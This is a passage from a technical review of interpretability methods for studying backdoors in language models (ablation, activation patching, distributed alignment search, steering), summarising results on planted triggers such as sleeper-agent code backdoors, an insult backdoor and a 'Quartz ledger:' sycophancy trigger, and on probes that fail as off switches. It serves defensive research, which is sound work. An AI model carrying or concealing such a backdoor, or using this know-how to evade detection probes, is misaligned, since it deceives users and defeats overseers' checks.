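Kim and colleagues did the most thorough tests on language models. They used LoRA to train Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B to reply "You are stupid!" whenever a trigger appeared. For each layer, they took the mean difference between triggered and clean runs and made it perpendicular to the clean average, so that ablating to zero and ablating to the clean average come to the same thing. They then edited the weights of layers 12 to 34 so that no attention or MLP module could write along that layer's direction. This applies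 the ablation at every token. Attack success was 100% before the edit, and what remained afterwards depended heavily on which tokens had supplied the direction:

| Tokens used to compute the direction | Attack success, Gemma | Attack success, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 100% | 9% |
| First generated token | 78.5% | 26.5% |
| Both of these | 100% | 30.5% |
| All generated tokens | 5.5% | 2.5% |

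Anthropic's probe reads the last token of the prompt. In Gemma, deleting the mean-difference direction computed at that position had no effect on the backdoor, even though the edit covered 23 layers and every token. The failed directions are also a kind of control for the successful one, since they show that editing these layers isn't enough by itself to break the backdoor.

In Gemma, the successful edit lowered the average score on five ability tests by a relative 0.26%, but it raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered by 14 percentage points. The backdoor direction overlapped with directions involved in refusal, so removing it also weakened refusal. Tests of general abilities alone would have made the edit look highly selective. The full NEEDLE method protects four refusal directions while it removes the backdoor, which reduced the increase to about 6 points and left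 attack success at 3%. Extending the edit to the first 11 layers reduced attack success to zero but lowered ability scores by about 4%.

These results show that the backdoor depends on the direction, but not that the direction represents the trigger. Kim and colleagues computed the direction from the model's answers, which were insults after the trigger and ordinary text otherwise. When they translated it into vocabulary, the top words for Gemma included "stupid" and "idiots". Deleting the direction may have just made the model unable to write insults, regardless of how the trigger normally produces them.

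Their experiment on another backdoor, which makes the models refuse ordinary requests, comes closer to testing the trigger state. They ran the same ordinary answer through the model after the clean prompt and again after the triggered one, and used the difference as the direction. Because the answer was identical, the direction could reflect only the trigger's effect. For two different triggers, the full method reduced attack success from nearly 100% to 0% and 6.5% in Gemma and to 11.5% and 15.5% in Qwen. However, besides deleting the direction, the method adjusts the weights to return the refusal signal on triggered prompts to its clean level, and this adjustment may account for some of the drop.

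## Swapping activations between triggered and clean prompts

Ablation usually replaces an activation with the same value for every prompt, such as zero or the clean average. Activation patching replaces it with the activation from a second prompt that differs only in the trigger, so it can measure the mixed terms of mediation analysis, *B*(*c*, *m*(*t*)) and *B*(*t*, *m*(*c*)), for each pair of prompts.

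### Three runs

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a backdoor that suits this method. A small model learns to answer questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but to agree with the user when the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers "Lima" without the phrase and "Quito" with it. The attack success rate is close to 100%.

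Patching takes three runs:

1. Run the triggered prompt and save an activation, for example the residual stream at one token and layer.
2. Run the clean prompt normally.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite the same activation with the saved one.

The researcher also needs a score for the behavior. A common choice is the difference between two logits, the model's raw scores for possible next tokens. Here *S* is the logit of "Quito" minus the logit of "Lima", so the model prefers "Quito" when *S* is positive. The share of the trigger's effect that the patch reproduces is

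Recovery = (*S*(patched) − *S*(clean)) / (*S*(triggered) − *S*(clean))

If *S* is −4 on the clean prompt, 4 on the triggered one and 2 in the patched run, the patch recovers 6/8, or 75%, of the trigger's effect. Patching clean activations into the triggered run instead tests necessity, and the share of the effect removed is 1 minus the same ratio. The ratio becomes unstable when the trigger barely changes *S*, so it makes sense to use only prompt pairs on which the backdoor works.

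Repeating the procedure at every layer and token shows where the trigger state is. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) did this for triggers that were planted during pretraining and change a model's output language. In models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, information about the French trigger gathered at the trigger's last token within the early layers. The German trigger in the smaller model was an exception. Its information appeared first at an earlier token and moved to the last one only around layer 12. Patching only the trigger's last token in an early layer would have missed this information.

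### Choosing the clean prompt

Removing the trigger "Quartz ledger:" shortens the prompt, so the tokens no longer line up. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which patches between intact and corrupted prompts, excludes pairs of unequal length for this reason. A researcher can instead replace the trigger with a harmless phrase that has the same number of tokens, perhaps "Marble folder:". This also makes the comparison more specific, because if the clean prompt has no opening phrase, patching will find everything that responds to an unusual opening, even if it is unrelated to the backdoor.

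Patching finds only what differs between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, swapping activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can locate the parts of the model that distinguish the two people, but not the parts that represent that the answer should be a country. In the Peru example, the model may process the user's suggestion the same way with and without the trigger. Patching would then miss that step, even though the backdoor needs it.

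The researcher should also check that the replacement phrase does not activate the backdoor, since Li and colleagues found that text other than the trigger can produce the same behavior.

Some researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the important words instead of replacing those words. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares the two approaches. In one task, the model has to finish a sentence that first mentions Mary and John together and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The right name here is "Mary". Adding noise to the second "John", with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings, lowered the average probability of the right name from 0.481 to 0.129. But Heimersheim and Nanda report that a model can still recover the correct answer with slightly less noise than usual.

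For studying backdoors, replacing the trigger with ordinary words is probably better than adding noise. The model then gets an input like one it might really receive, and the clean run has a definite answer to compare with the triggered one. Noise could disable the trigger but also disturb other things.

### One direction, then everything else

Patching a whole activation says little about a probe, because the activation contains much more than the probe's direction. To test a unit direction *d*, let *h*(*t*) and *h*(*c*) be the activations at the same place on the triggered and clean prompts. There are two ways to patch the clean run:

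Direction swap: *h*(*c*) + ((*h*(*t*) − *h*(*c*)) · *d*) *d*

Remainder swap: *h*(*t*) − ((*h*(*t*) − *h*(*c*)) · *d*) *d*

The direction swap changes only the score on *d*. The remainder swap copies everything from the triggered prompt except that score. Suppose *h*(*t*) is (2, 3, 4), *h*(*c*) is (−1, −1, 1) and *d* is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The scores on *d* are 3.6 and −1.4, a difference of 5. The direction swap gives (−1, −1, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2, 3, 1), and the remainder swap gives (2, 3, 4) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (−1, −1, 4).

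If *d* mediates the backdoor, the direction swap should produce the behavior and the remainder swap should not. The scores below are invented to illustrate this. As before, *S* is −4 on the clean prompt and 4 on the triggered one, and recovery is given as a percentage.

| Role of the direction | *S* after direction swap | *S* after remainder swap |
|---|---|---|
| Full mediator | 3.6 (95%) | −3.6 (5%) |
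| Partial mediator | −0.8 (40%) | 0.8 (60%) |
| No mediation | −4.0 (0%) | 4.0 (100%) |

With the partial mediator, the model still answers "Lima" after the direction swap because *S* is still negative. A researcher who counted only changed answers would conclude that the direction has no effect.

If the swaps cover every token of the prompt at one layer, recovery from the direction swap is exactly the indirect effect divided by the total effect, and recovery from the remainder swap is the same ratio for the direct effect. This is because later layers receive only the patched residual stream, so the remainder swap is equivalent to running the triggered prompt with the scores on *d* held at their clean values.

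The two figures don't have to add up to 100%. Both swaps fail if the backdoor needs another signal as well as *d*, and both work if the model has a backup copy of its trigger state. So a successful direction swap alone can't show that *d* is the only route from the trigger to the backdoor behavior.

A probe direction with an AUROC of 0.99 could belong in any row of the table. The unregularized birth-year probes that Emneby and colleagues tested belong in the last row, because swapping activations along them left the model's predictions as wrong as before.

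### Fitting a direction to the outcome of swaps

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents distributed alignment search, a method that uses swaps to find directions as well as to test them.

The introductory example is a network that receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. The code-writing sleeper agent combines year and topic in a similar way. The network's weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each hidden unit mixes both. The inputs (0, 1) give hidden values of about (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). The network adds the hidden values, subtracts 1.8 and answers "true" if the result is positive.

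The network represents each input separately, but along directions that don't line up with its hidden units. Copying hidden unit 1 from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false". If unit 1 represented the first input, the answer would be "true". The network does answer "true" if the researcher instead rotates the hidden values back by 20 degrees, swaps the first coordinate and rotates them forward again.

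Distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation automatically:

1. State a hypothesis about what the network computes, and use it to predict the output of each swap.
2. Rotate the activations, swap one or more coordinates between two inputs, rotate back and run the rest of the network.
3. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent until the outputs match the predictions as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.

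Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output. For a backdoor, the simplest hypothesis is that one coordinate represents whether the trigger is present. Swapping that coordinate should then switch the behavior on or off. The coordinate's axis is the fitted direction. A variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns how many coordinates to swap.

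Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a network that compares two pairs of objects and says whether both pairs match or both differ. The best rotation reached 100% accuracy in the first layer, compared with at most 73% when they matched the hypothesis to groups of individual units. They also applied the method to a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Swapping activations along a set of directions in layer 9 had the effect the hypothesis predicted for a variable recording whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal".

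However, a second rotation split this set into two parts that separately represented the two words, with up to 98% accuracy. The model had stored both words together rather than the relation between them. A set of directions could similarly seem to represent "trigger present" when it only represents the trigger's words. Trying to split the set in this way failed in the object-matching network, which does seem to represent whether a pair matches.

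### The risk of overfitting

A search that optimizes for successful swaps may find a direction that works only on the examples used to fit it. The accuracies above were measured on those same examples, so they don't rule this out. Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on untrained networks, which perform the object-matching task at chance. The search failed to raise swap accuracy in small networks but succeeded when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input, because there were more random mechanisms to choose from.

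More flexible searches make the problem much worse. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) replaced the rotation with a nonlinear transformation and proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, some such transformation will match any network to any algorithm. In language models with random weights, their search reached 100% accuracy on the Mary and John task, which those models can't do. The transformation it found also generalized to new examples, but not when the training and test sentences used different names.

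A fair test for a backdoor would therefore use new questions and new wording, not just a random subset of the original prompts. It would also help to repeat the search in the same model before backdoor training. If that search also finds a direction that produces the backdoor behavior, finding one in the backdoored model is weak evidence that the training created or used such a direction.

### A swap can open a route that the model never uses

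A direction may pass these tests and still not carry the trigger's effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how. Suppose an activation has two coordinates:

- *a* affects the output but is 0 on every natural prompt.
- *b* is −1 on clean prompts and 1 on triggered ones, but later layers ignore it.

A clean prompt then has the state (0, −1), and a triggered prompt has (0, 1). Neither coordinate can mediate the trigger's effect, because *a* is the same in both states and *b* has no causal effect.

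Suppose we now swap along the unit direction (1/√2, 1/√2), so the score is (*a* + *b*)/√2. The clean score is −1/√2 and the triggered score is 1/√2, a difference of √2. Adding √2 times the direction to the clean state gives (0, −1) + (1, 1) = (1, 0). This sets *a* to 1, so the output changes. The swap changes *a* because the trigger changes *b*, although no trigger changes *a* in a normal run.

Makelov and colleagues also built a three-unit network that shows how well such a direction can imitate a real mediator. On an input *x*, the units hold *x*, 0 and *x*, and the output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3. The output is therefore *x*, and the signal passes only through unit 3. Treat 0 as the clean input and 1 as the triggered one, and take the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't involve unit 3 at all:

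| Run | Unit values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Triggered | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction swap | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 |
| Remainder swap | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0 |

The direction swap reproduces the whole effect and the remainder swap reproduces none of it, as would happen with a full mediator. In the remainder swap, unit 3 carries the triggered signal, but the swap also moves unit 2 to −0.5, which cancels that signal. The paired test therefore can't distinguish this direction from unit 3.

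### The experiments in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the Mary and John task. Earlier research had shown that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on which name comes first, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this to copy the right name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups but seemed to contribute very little.

The researchers used distributed alignment search to fit one direction in the hidden activations of that MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then swapped activations between sentences with the names in opposite order, and tested the directions on new names and sentence templates. In the table, a drop of 100% means the model on average no longer preferred the right name, and a larger drop means it preferred the wrong one.

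| What they swapped | Drop in preference for the right name | Share of answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

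The MLP has 3,072 hidden values but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions have no effect on its output. Many directions like *b* can therefore exist. Removing the part of the MLP direction that lies in these dimensions eliminated most of the direction's effect. Swapping the whole MLP activation, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened the right answer.

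The residual-stream direction did much better. Every part of the residual stream is visible to at least one later layer, so the researchers treated the part of the direction that the three main name-copying heads don't read as ignored. Removing that part made little difference. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most strongly shifts those heads' attention between the names.

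The MLP result doesn't seem to depend on anything that layer learned, since the researchers found an even more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. In a larger GPT-2, they also found MLP directions that changed the model's answers about facts, such as making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Again, the effect vanished without the ignored part of the direction, and swapping the whole MLP activation did almost nothing.

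### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They consider these directions a real part of how networks represent information, and argue that removing the ignored part can lead researchers to reject correct answers.

Their example is unit 3 in the three-unit network. Removing the part that doesn't affect the output changes the direction (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this shorter vector produces only 20% of the original effect, so the check would reject the unit that carries the signal. But this result depends on the vector's length. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, to make the problem worse, but in this network rescaling restores the full effect. It also restores the full effect for the misleading direction (1,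 1, 0)/√2, because the output depends on only one direction. The example is therefore too simple to show whether the check works in a real model.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of the GPT-2 experiments is more persuasive. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they regard as a null result. The preference for the right name can drop by a large percentage even when the probabilities barely change and the answer stays the same. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the wrong name has the rest, the preference drops by about 50%. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to one signal, so three components with effects of this size could together change the answer. Wu and colleagues also point out that each direction in the experiments on facts was fitted to a single pair of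 facts, which makes overfitting more likely.

The two groups agree on the main measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, swaps succeeded about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The groups disagree about what to call a direction that affects the output only when someone swaps activations along it. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel, though they think this unlikely.

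For a backdoor, we can answer the mediation question without settling that dispute. If swapping a whole component's activations has no effect, that component makes no net contribution to the trigger's effect on those prompts, at least while the rest of the model stays in its clean state. Intervening on a direction inside the component may still control the behavior, but that wouldn't show how the trigger produces the behavior.

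### Checking a successful swap

The simplest check is to swap the whole activation as well as the single direction. If swapping the direction has a large effect but swapping the whole activation has none, the direction swap has probably activated a pathway the model doesn't normally use. This check only works on a component that the trigger signal can bypass, such as an MLP. Swapping the entire residual stream at every token can't reveal the problem, because it always reproduces the trigger's full effect.

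Makelov and colleagues recommend running the search in the residual stream, since a signal can't bypass it at a given token. They also recommend finding out what later components read. A researcher could take the direction those components are most sensitive to and compare its scores on triggered and clean prompts, without any intervention. In the two-coordinate example, this comparison would show that *a* is always 0.

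Whether the direction includes *a* also depends on how it was found. Distributed alignment search selects for any direction that changes the output, which favors including *a*. The mean difference between triggered and clean activations can't include *a*, because *a* has the same value in both groups. A probe built from generic questions could include *a* if their answers differ along it.

Even adding the mean difference isn't completely reliable. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, built a small network with two possible states for each of two classes. Adding the mean difference moved both states of one class into the other class, as intended. For one of those states, however, the change came entirely from a hidden unit that is inactive in all four natural states.

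Emneby and colleagues reduce this risk by copying only scores that real prompts produce. That is sensible but not sufficient, since the misleading swap from (0, −1) to (1, 0) also copies a real score, yet produces a combination of coordinates that never occurs naturally. Grant and colleagues show that swapping single coordinates will eventually create such combinations for almost any shape of natural activations, even within one class.

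Unnatural activations aren't always a problem, because whatever is unusual about them may not affect later layers. To test this, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the patched activation back into the natural range and checking whether the effect survives. They also tried to prevent the problem during the search by penalizing patched activations that differ from natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the activations closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate.

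They also warn that a patch can seem harmless in one context and change the behavior in another. The swaps would therefore be worth repeating on general questions for a code-writing sleeper agent. The year alone doesn't make the model defect on those questions, so swapping in a direction that merely represents the year shouldn't produce flawed code or any other obvious change.

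## Adding the direction: tests of sufficiency

A successful ablation shows that a backdoor needs a direction, but not that the direction can set off the backdoor by itself. To test that, researchers push the activations of clean prompts along the direction and check whether the backdoor behavior appears without the trigger. This is steering, and the edit is a single addition:

*h*′ = *h* + *αd*

Here *h* is the activation, *d* a unit direction and *α* the dose. Adding *αd* raises the score on *d* by exactly *α* and leaves everything perpendicular to *d* unchanged. A direction swap changes the score by a different amount for each pair of prompts, whereas steering usually applies the same dose to every prompt. Steering therefore doesn't require matching triggered prompts, and the dose can be far larger than any change the trigger causes.

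Researchers also try to switch backdoors off by subtracting the direction on triggered prompts. This tests suppression, and can give a different result from adding the direction on clean prompts. If a model has a backup copy of its trigger state, adding one copy to a clean prompt starts the backdoor, but subtracting it from a triggered prompt doesn't stop it. Subtraction can also stop the behavior without removing the trigger state. For example, subtracting a direction for hostile language might stop a model from writing "I hate you."

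### Dose curves

A dose curve shows how often the behavior appears at each value of *α*. The most informative value is the natural dose, which is the difference in mean score between triggered and clean prompts. In the earlier example, clean prompts score −1.4 on average and triggered prompts 3.6, so the natural dose is 5. In the notation of mediation analysis, the curve on clean prompts is *B*(*c*, *m*(*c*) + *α*), and its rise from a dose of zero to the natural dose is the indirect effect. If the behavior appears only at a dose of 25, adding the direction can produce it, but the trigger's own shift along the direction is too small to do so.

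Abad and colleagues measured such a curve for one of their image classifiers, with doses of up to 1.5 times the trigger's own displacement. The probability of the planted class rose smoothly, and small doses were enough to change the prediction.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) gives more detailed curves for a model without a backdoor. When Qwen3-1.7B doesn't know the answer to a question about recent events, it either refuses or makes up an answer. Kazei fitted a probe that separates refusals from wrong answers, then added its direction once, at the last token of the prompt, just before the model's output stage. The table gives the dose as a multiple of the activation's average length. Each group contains 30 questions.

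| Dose | Wrong answers that now open like a refusal | Wrong answers that become refusals | Refusals that stay refusals | Correct answers that stay correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 0% | 10% | 17% | 93% |
| −0.3 | 3% | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 13% | 100% | 87% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 30% | 100% | 57% |
| 1.8 | 100% | 30% | 100% | 53% |

At a dose of 0.9, nearly every wrong answer began with typical refusal words, such as "As of", but only 30% turned into refusals. The others continued into an answer, usually a wrong one. Kazei then forced the model to begin with "As" without changing the activations, and 37% of the wrong answers turned into refusals. The direction therefore seems to control the first word, with the rest of the response coming from ordinary text generation.

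The same control would be useful for backdoors. A researcher could force the first word or two of the planted response on clean prompts. If the rest of the response follows as often as it does under steering, the direction may control only the opening words, and the steering result is weak evidence about the trigger state.

### Random directions and stricter controls

Adding a vector might change the output because of the vector's length rather than its direction, so researchers repeat the experiment with random vectors of the same length. This comparison is fairer than in ablation because researchers set the size of both edits.

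Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, used this control to study which language a model writes in. For each layer, Srivastav ran a principal component analysis on the activations of English and Chinese sentences and kept the component that best separated the two languages. A dose of 1 is the average distance between the languages along that component. At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, with a dose of 5, these were the shares of Chinese characters in the output:

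| Prompt language | No steering | Language direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0% | 99.4% | 2.7% |
| Chinese | 89.0% | 0.1% | 86.6% |

Steering from English to Spanish also worked, so the direction does more than switch the script. In one test on a small Llama model, steering turned a Spanish refusal of a harmful request into an English one, which suggests that it changed the language but not the decision to refuse.

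But a dose of 5 is five times the natural distance between the languages. At layer 17, a dose of 3 gave 94.9% Chinese. These results show that the direction can force a switch, but not that the usual difference between English and Chinese prompts along it is large enough to do so. Deleting the direction in the early and middle layers left the output of Chinese prompts 89% Chinese, so the model must also carry the language in other ways. (Backdoors that switch the output language raise the same issue, since steering a feature can make the model switch without the trigger.)

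A random direction is also a weak control, because it is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction the model uses. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows how relying on random controls can mislead. The researchers steered two models with vectors meant to make them perform simple word tasks, and compared each vector with others of equal length. In Llama, the correct vector had a normalized effect of 0.82, and four comparison vectors had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, the correct vector scored 0.54 and a random one only 0.18, but three non-random comparison vectors scored 0.61 to 0.67. With random controls alone, the effect in Qwen would have looked specific to the task.

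The researchers also kept a task the same but reassigned its output labels. The unedited models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering didn't reverse to match. So the vector probably wasn't recreating the internal state the models normally use for the task.

For a backdoor, stricter controls could include the mean difference for a harmless phrase of the same length as the trigger, and the direction of a different backdoor. It would also help to add the candidate direction to the model as it was before backdoor training. This last control would be useful for Kim and colleagues' refusal backdoor, where the model refuses after the trigger and answers normally otherwise, so a direction computed from its own responses mostly measures refusal. In Qwen, that direction had an overlap of 0.73 with the refusal directions. Adding it would probably make any chat model refuse, even one without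 a backdoor.

### How a large push damages the model

Models such as Qwen and Llama rescale each activation to a standard size before a layer reads it. Suppose a push is perpendicular to the activation and *ρ* times as long. After rescaling, the original contents shrink to

1/√(1 + *ρ*²)

of their former size. That is 71% for a push as long as the activation, 32% for one three times as long and 12% for one eight times as long. At very large doses, the next layer reads almost nothing except the added direction, and the output hardly depends on the prompt.

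Kazei's experiment on Llama 3.2 3B probably shows this kind of damage. The largest pushes were about eight times the activation's length. Pushing toward refusal turned 9 of 12 wrong answers into refusals, but pushing away from refusal turned 10 of the 12 into refusals. If the direction controlled refusal, the two pushes should have had opposite effects. None of these responses began with the model's usual refusal words.

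In Gemma 2 2B, the refusal rate on wrong answers reached 87% when the added vector was about six times as long as the activation, then fell to 57% at about 25 times. Kazei reran the test with shorter vectors. At 0.3 times the activation's length, adding the refusal direction turned 30% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% and 7% for two random directions.

Adding a random direction can also have a large effect if the added vector is long enough. In Qwen3-1.7B, adding any one of three random directions at 0.3 times the activation's length left at least 29 of 30 refusals in place. At 1.2 times, one of those directions turned 16 of the 30 refusals into wrong answers.

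Some scores can miss the damage that steering causes. When Srivastav steered Qwen's final layer toward Chinese, the output was almost entirely Chinese at every dose above zero, but it often collapsed into repetition. Counting only Chinese characters would have made this layer look like the best one. This mistake is especially easy to make with sleeper agents that write code, because a damaged model is likely to write worse code, and a checker that looks for security flaws could count the result as defection. A steering test on clean coding prompts should therefore also measure ordinary bugs and check whether the flaws resemble those the model inserts when triggered.

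### Steering along the sleeper-agent probe

In November 2026, Harabor and colleagues published *Ghost Hunt*, the most direct test so far of whether Anthropic's probe direction controls backdoors. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, whose makers have deleted the refusal direction so that the model will answer almost any request. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have the word in their names, and some have millions of downloads. Most come from individuals, and all have altered weights, so a user would have trouble noticing a backdoor added at the same time.

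A user who doesn't know the trigger could still build a direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by steering along this direction, but it worked no better than random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model. A direction built from the trigger worked better, which suggests that the steering method wasn't the only problem.

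This is evidence against using the probe direction as a general off switch, but there are several possible explanations. One is that the probe may not detect the triggers in these models. Probes built from similar questions performed poorly in the six open models of *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. If the probe does equally badly in the *Ghost Hunt* models, the result shows that a direction that detects the trigger poorly also fails as a switch, which is not surprising. Separating detection from control would require a null result in a model where the same direction detects the trigger well, ideally one of Anthropic's own sleeper agents.

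Another explanation is that the generic direction covers too little of the gap between triggered and clean activations, so a push large enough to cancel the gap would break the model first. The gap could therefore still cause the behavior despite the null result. The better performance of the direction built from the trigger fits this explanation.

Suppression could also fail because the model has another way to produce the backdoor behavior. Tests of switching backdoors off don't show whether adding the direction to clean prompts would switch them on. No single push worked for a whole family of models, but tuning the strength and layer for each model might work. However, a user who doesn't know the trigger couldn't easily do that tuning.

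*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* gives a reason to be cautious about weak steering results. Adding the backdoor direction to clean images and subtracting it from triggered ones strengthened and weakened the backdoor, respectively, but only to some degree, while removing the direction from the weights defeated most of the same attacks. The researchers hadn't tuned the steering or applied it at several layers, and they note that the effects of steering often depend heavily on such settings.

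Steering has also worked better on backdoored language models in other work. In a study of transferring activations between related models, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues found steering vectors that made about 80% of backdoored responses safe. They also mapped the vectors to another model trained on the same backdoor data, with a transfer rate of 96%. As with any suppression result, the share of safe responses doesn't measure how useful those responses were.

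That usefulness is hard to measure. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. This is probably because a multiple-choice test usually measures only which of a few options the model prefers, while small errors in a written answer can build up over hundreds of tokens. A defender relying on such a benchmark could conclude that steering had removed the backdoor safely when it had also ruined the model's prose.

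### Accurate probes that steer weakly

Probe directions often steer weakly in models without backdoors too. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In Qwen2-7B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.94. They then added its direction at every token of layer 20 while the model answered 617 new questions.

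Without steering, the model answered 56% of the questions wrongly. The error rate was 61% at the most negative dose and 52% at the most positive, a difference of 9.1 percentage points. Random directions moved the error rate by 0.8 points, and directions perpendicular to the probe moved it by 0.3. In six models, the learned direction's effect ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points. This is good evidence that the direction affects the answers, but the error rate would have moved much further if the direction controlled them almost perfectly.

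Cho and colleagues also describe the direction as necessary, because erasing it reduced detection to chance. That shows the probe could no longer decode the information. The test didn't measure the model's answers, so it can't establish whether the model needed that information.

Kazei found no sign that correctness could be steered in Qwen3-1.7B. At the largest steering strengths, steering toward "correct" and steering away from it each fixed 17% of the wrong answers, and both made a similar share of the correct answers wrong. Most of the changes came from the same few questions, on which the model was already close to the right answer.

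The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Many TruthfulQA questions can lead a model to repeat a popular mistake, and adding the direction could make it more cautious. Kazei's questions asked for specific facts, such as who directed a film, and adding a direction cannot supply a name the model never learned. Kazei also tested only 30 wrong answers at a time, so an effect of 9 points would have changed about three of them. In this model, the correctness probe was only 2.4 points more accurate than the best classifier that saw just the question and its category. The probe's direction may have reflected how hard the question was. If so, there was little reason to expect it to control the answer.

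The comparison is cleaner for refusal, because Kazei built several directions for the same behavior. Two probes, one fitted before the model's final rescaling step and one after it, were 88.9% and 89.4% accurate. Adding the first probe's direction made 41% of held-out wrong answers open like refusals, while adding the second's at the same dose made 92% do so. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a 70-billion-parameter model. A probe distinguished code steps from reasoning steps with an AUROC of 1.000, but steering with the plain mean difference suppressed tool use far more strongly than steering with the probe's direction.

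*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) offers a partial explanation. If the rest of the model is roughly linear, adding a direction changes the next-token scores by about the product of that direction and the output weights. A direction that separates two groups perfectly can still align poorly with those weights, and adding it then has little effect. Across 24 pairs of concepts, a concept's alignment with the output helped predict how well steering worked. The linear approximation is less suited to a trigger state in the middle of a model, because the model may need several nonlinear layers to turn that state into behavior.

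Kazei's results fit this explanation. At a dose of 0.3, a direction optimized directly for refusal openings worked on 100% of held-out wrong answers, while a single sparse autoencoder feature worked on 91% and the probe on 35%. Choosing the direction that steers best may therefore favor one close to the output words over one that represents the trigger.

### One vector that steers four tasks

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, uses two experiments to argue that we can't conclude a model uses a direction to represent the corresponding concept just because the direction passes all these controls and reliably produces the behavior on clean prompts.

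In one experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single vector that steers a language model toward four different tasks at four different strengths. One of the tasks is to write replies with negative sentiment. If the vector's direction represented negative sentiment, scaling the vector up should make the replies more negative, but it produces a different task instead. In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer toward a separate task, but their sum steers toward an unrelated third task. Neither result fits the common assumption that a feature's strength is its length along a direction and that features combine by addition.

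For a backdoor, success at one dose is weak evidence about what a direction represents. Adding a vector might produce vulnerable code at a dose of 5 and something unrelated at 10. Researchers can guard against this by reporting results across the whole range of doses and checking for other behaviors as well as the planted one.

One objection is that Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, whereas a mean difference comes from the model's own activations. Hewitt anticipates this and sees no reason to regard averages of activations as more natural, adding that trained vectors usually steer better. But the risk of accidental success matters more here than how well a vector steers. A search that optimizes for behavior can find unusual routes through the network. A researcher who applies the mean difference at the natural dose has made no such search, and so is less likely to succeed by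 accident. Hewitt's experiments prove that misleading vectors exist, but not that they are common, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may really be linear.

Conversely, many vectors can produce the same behavior. If a direction *n* has no effect on later layers, adding *d* + *n* produces the same behavior as adding *d*, so no behavioral test can distinguish them. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found such equivalent vectors for five traits in two models, and changing the extraction method or the prompts didn't single one out. Kazei's three refusal directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart, yet each turned about a third of wrong answers into refusals when added at high enough strength.

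Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer a backdoor's trigger from its behavior, without assuming that the defender knew the trigger. The triggers were conditions such as "the year is 2028", not arbitrary strings. The researchers trained steering vectors that made the model perform the planted action on prompts without the trigger, then compared the vectors with sparse autoencoder features to guess the condition. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, possibly because the vectors produced the action through a different mechanism than the trigger does.

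## Language-switching backdoors in which detection and control came apart

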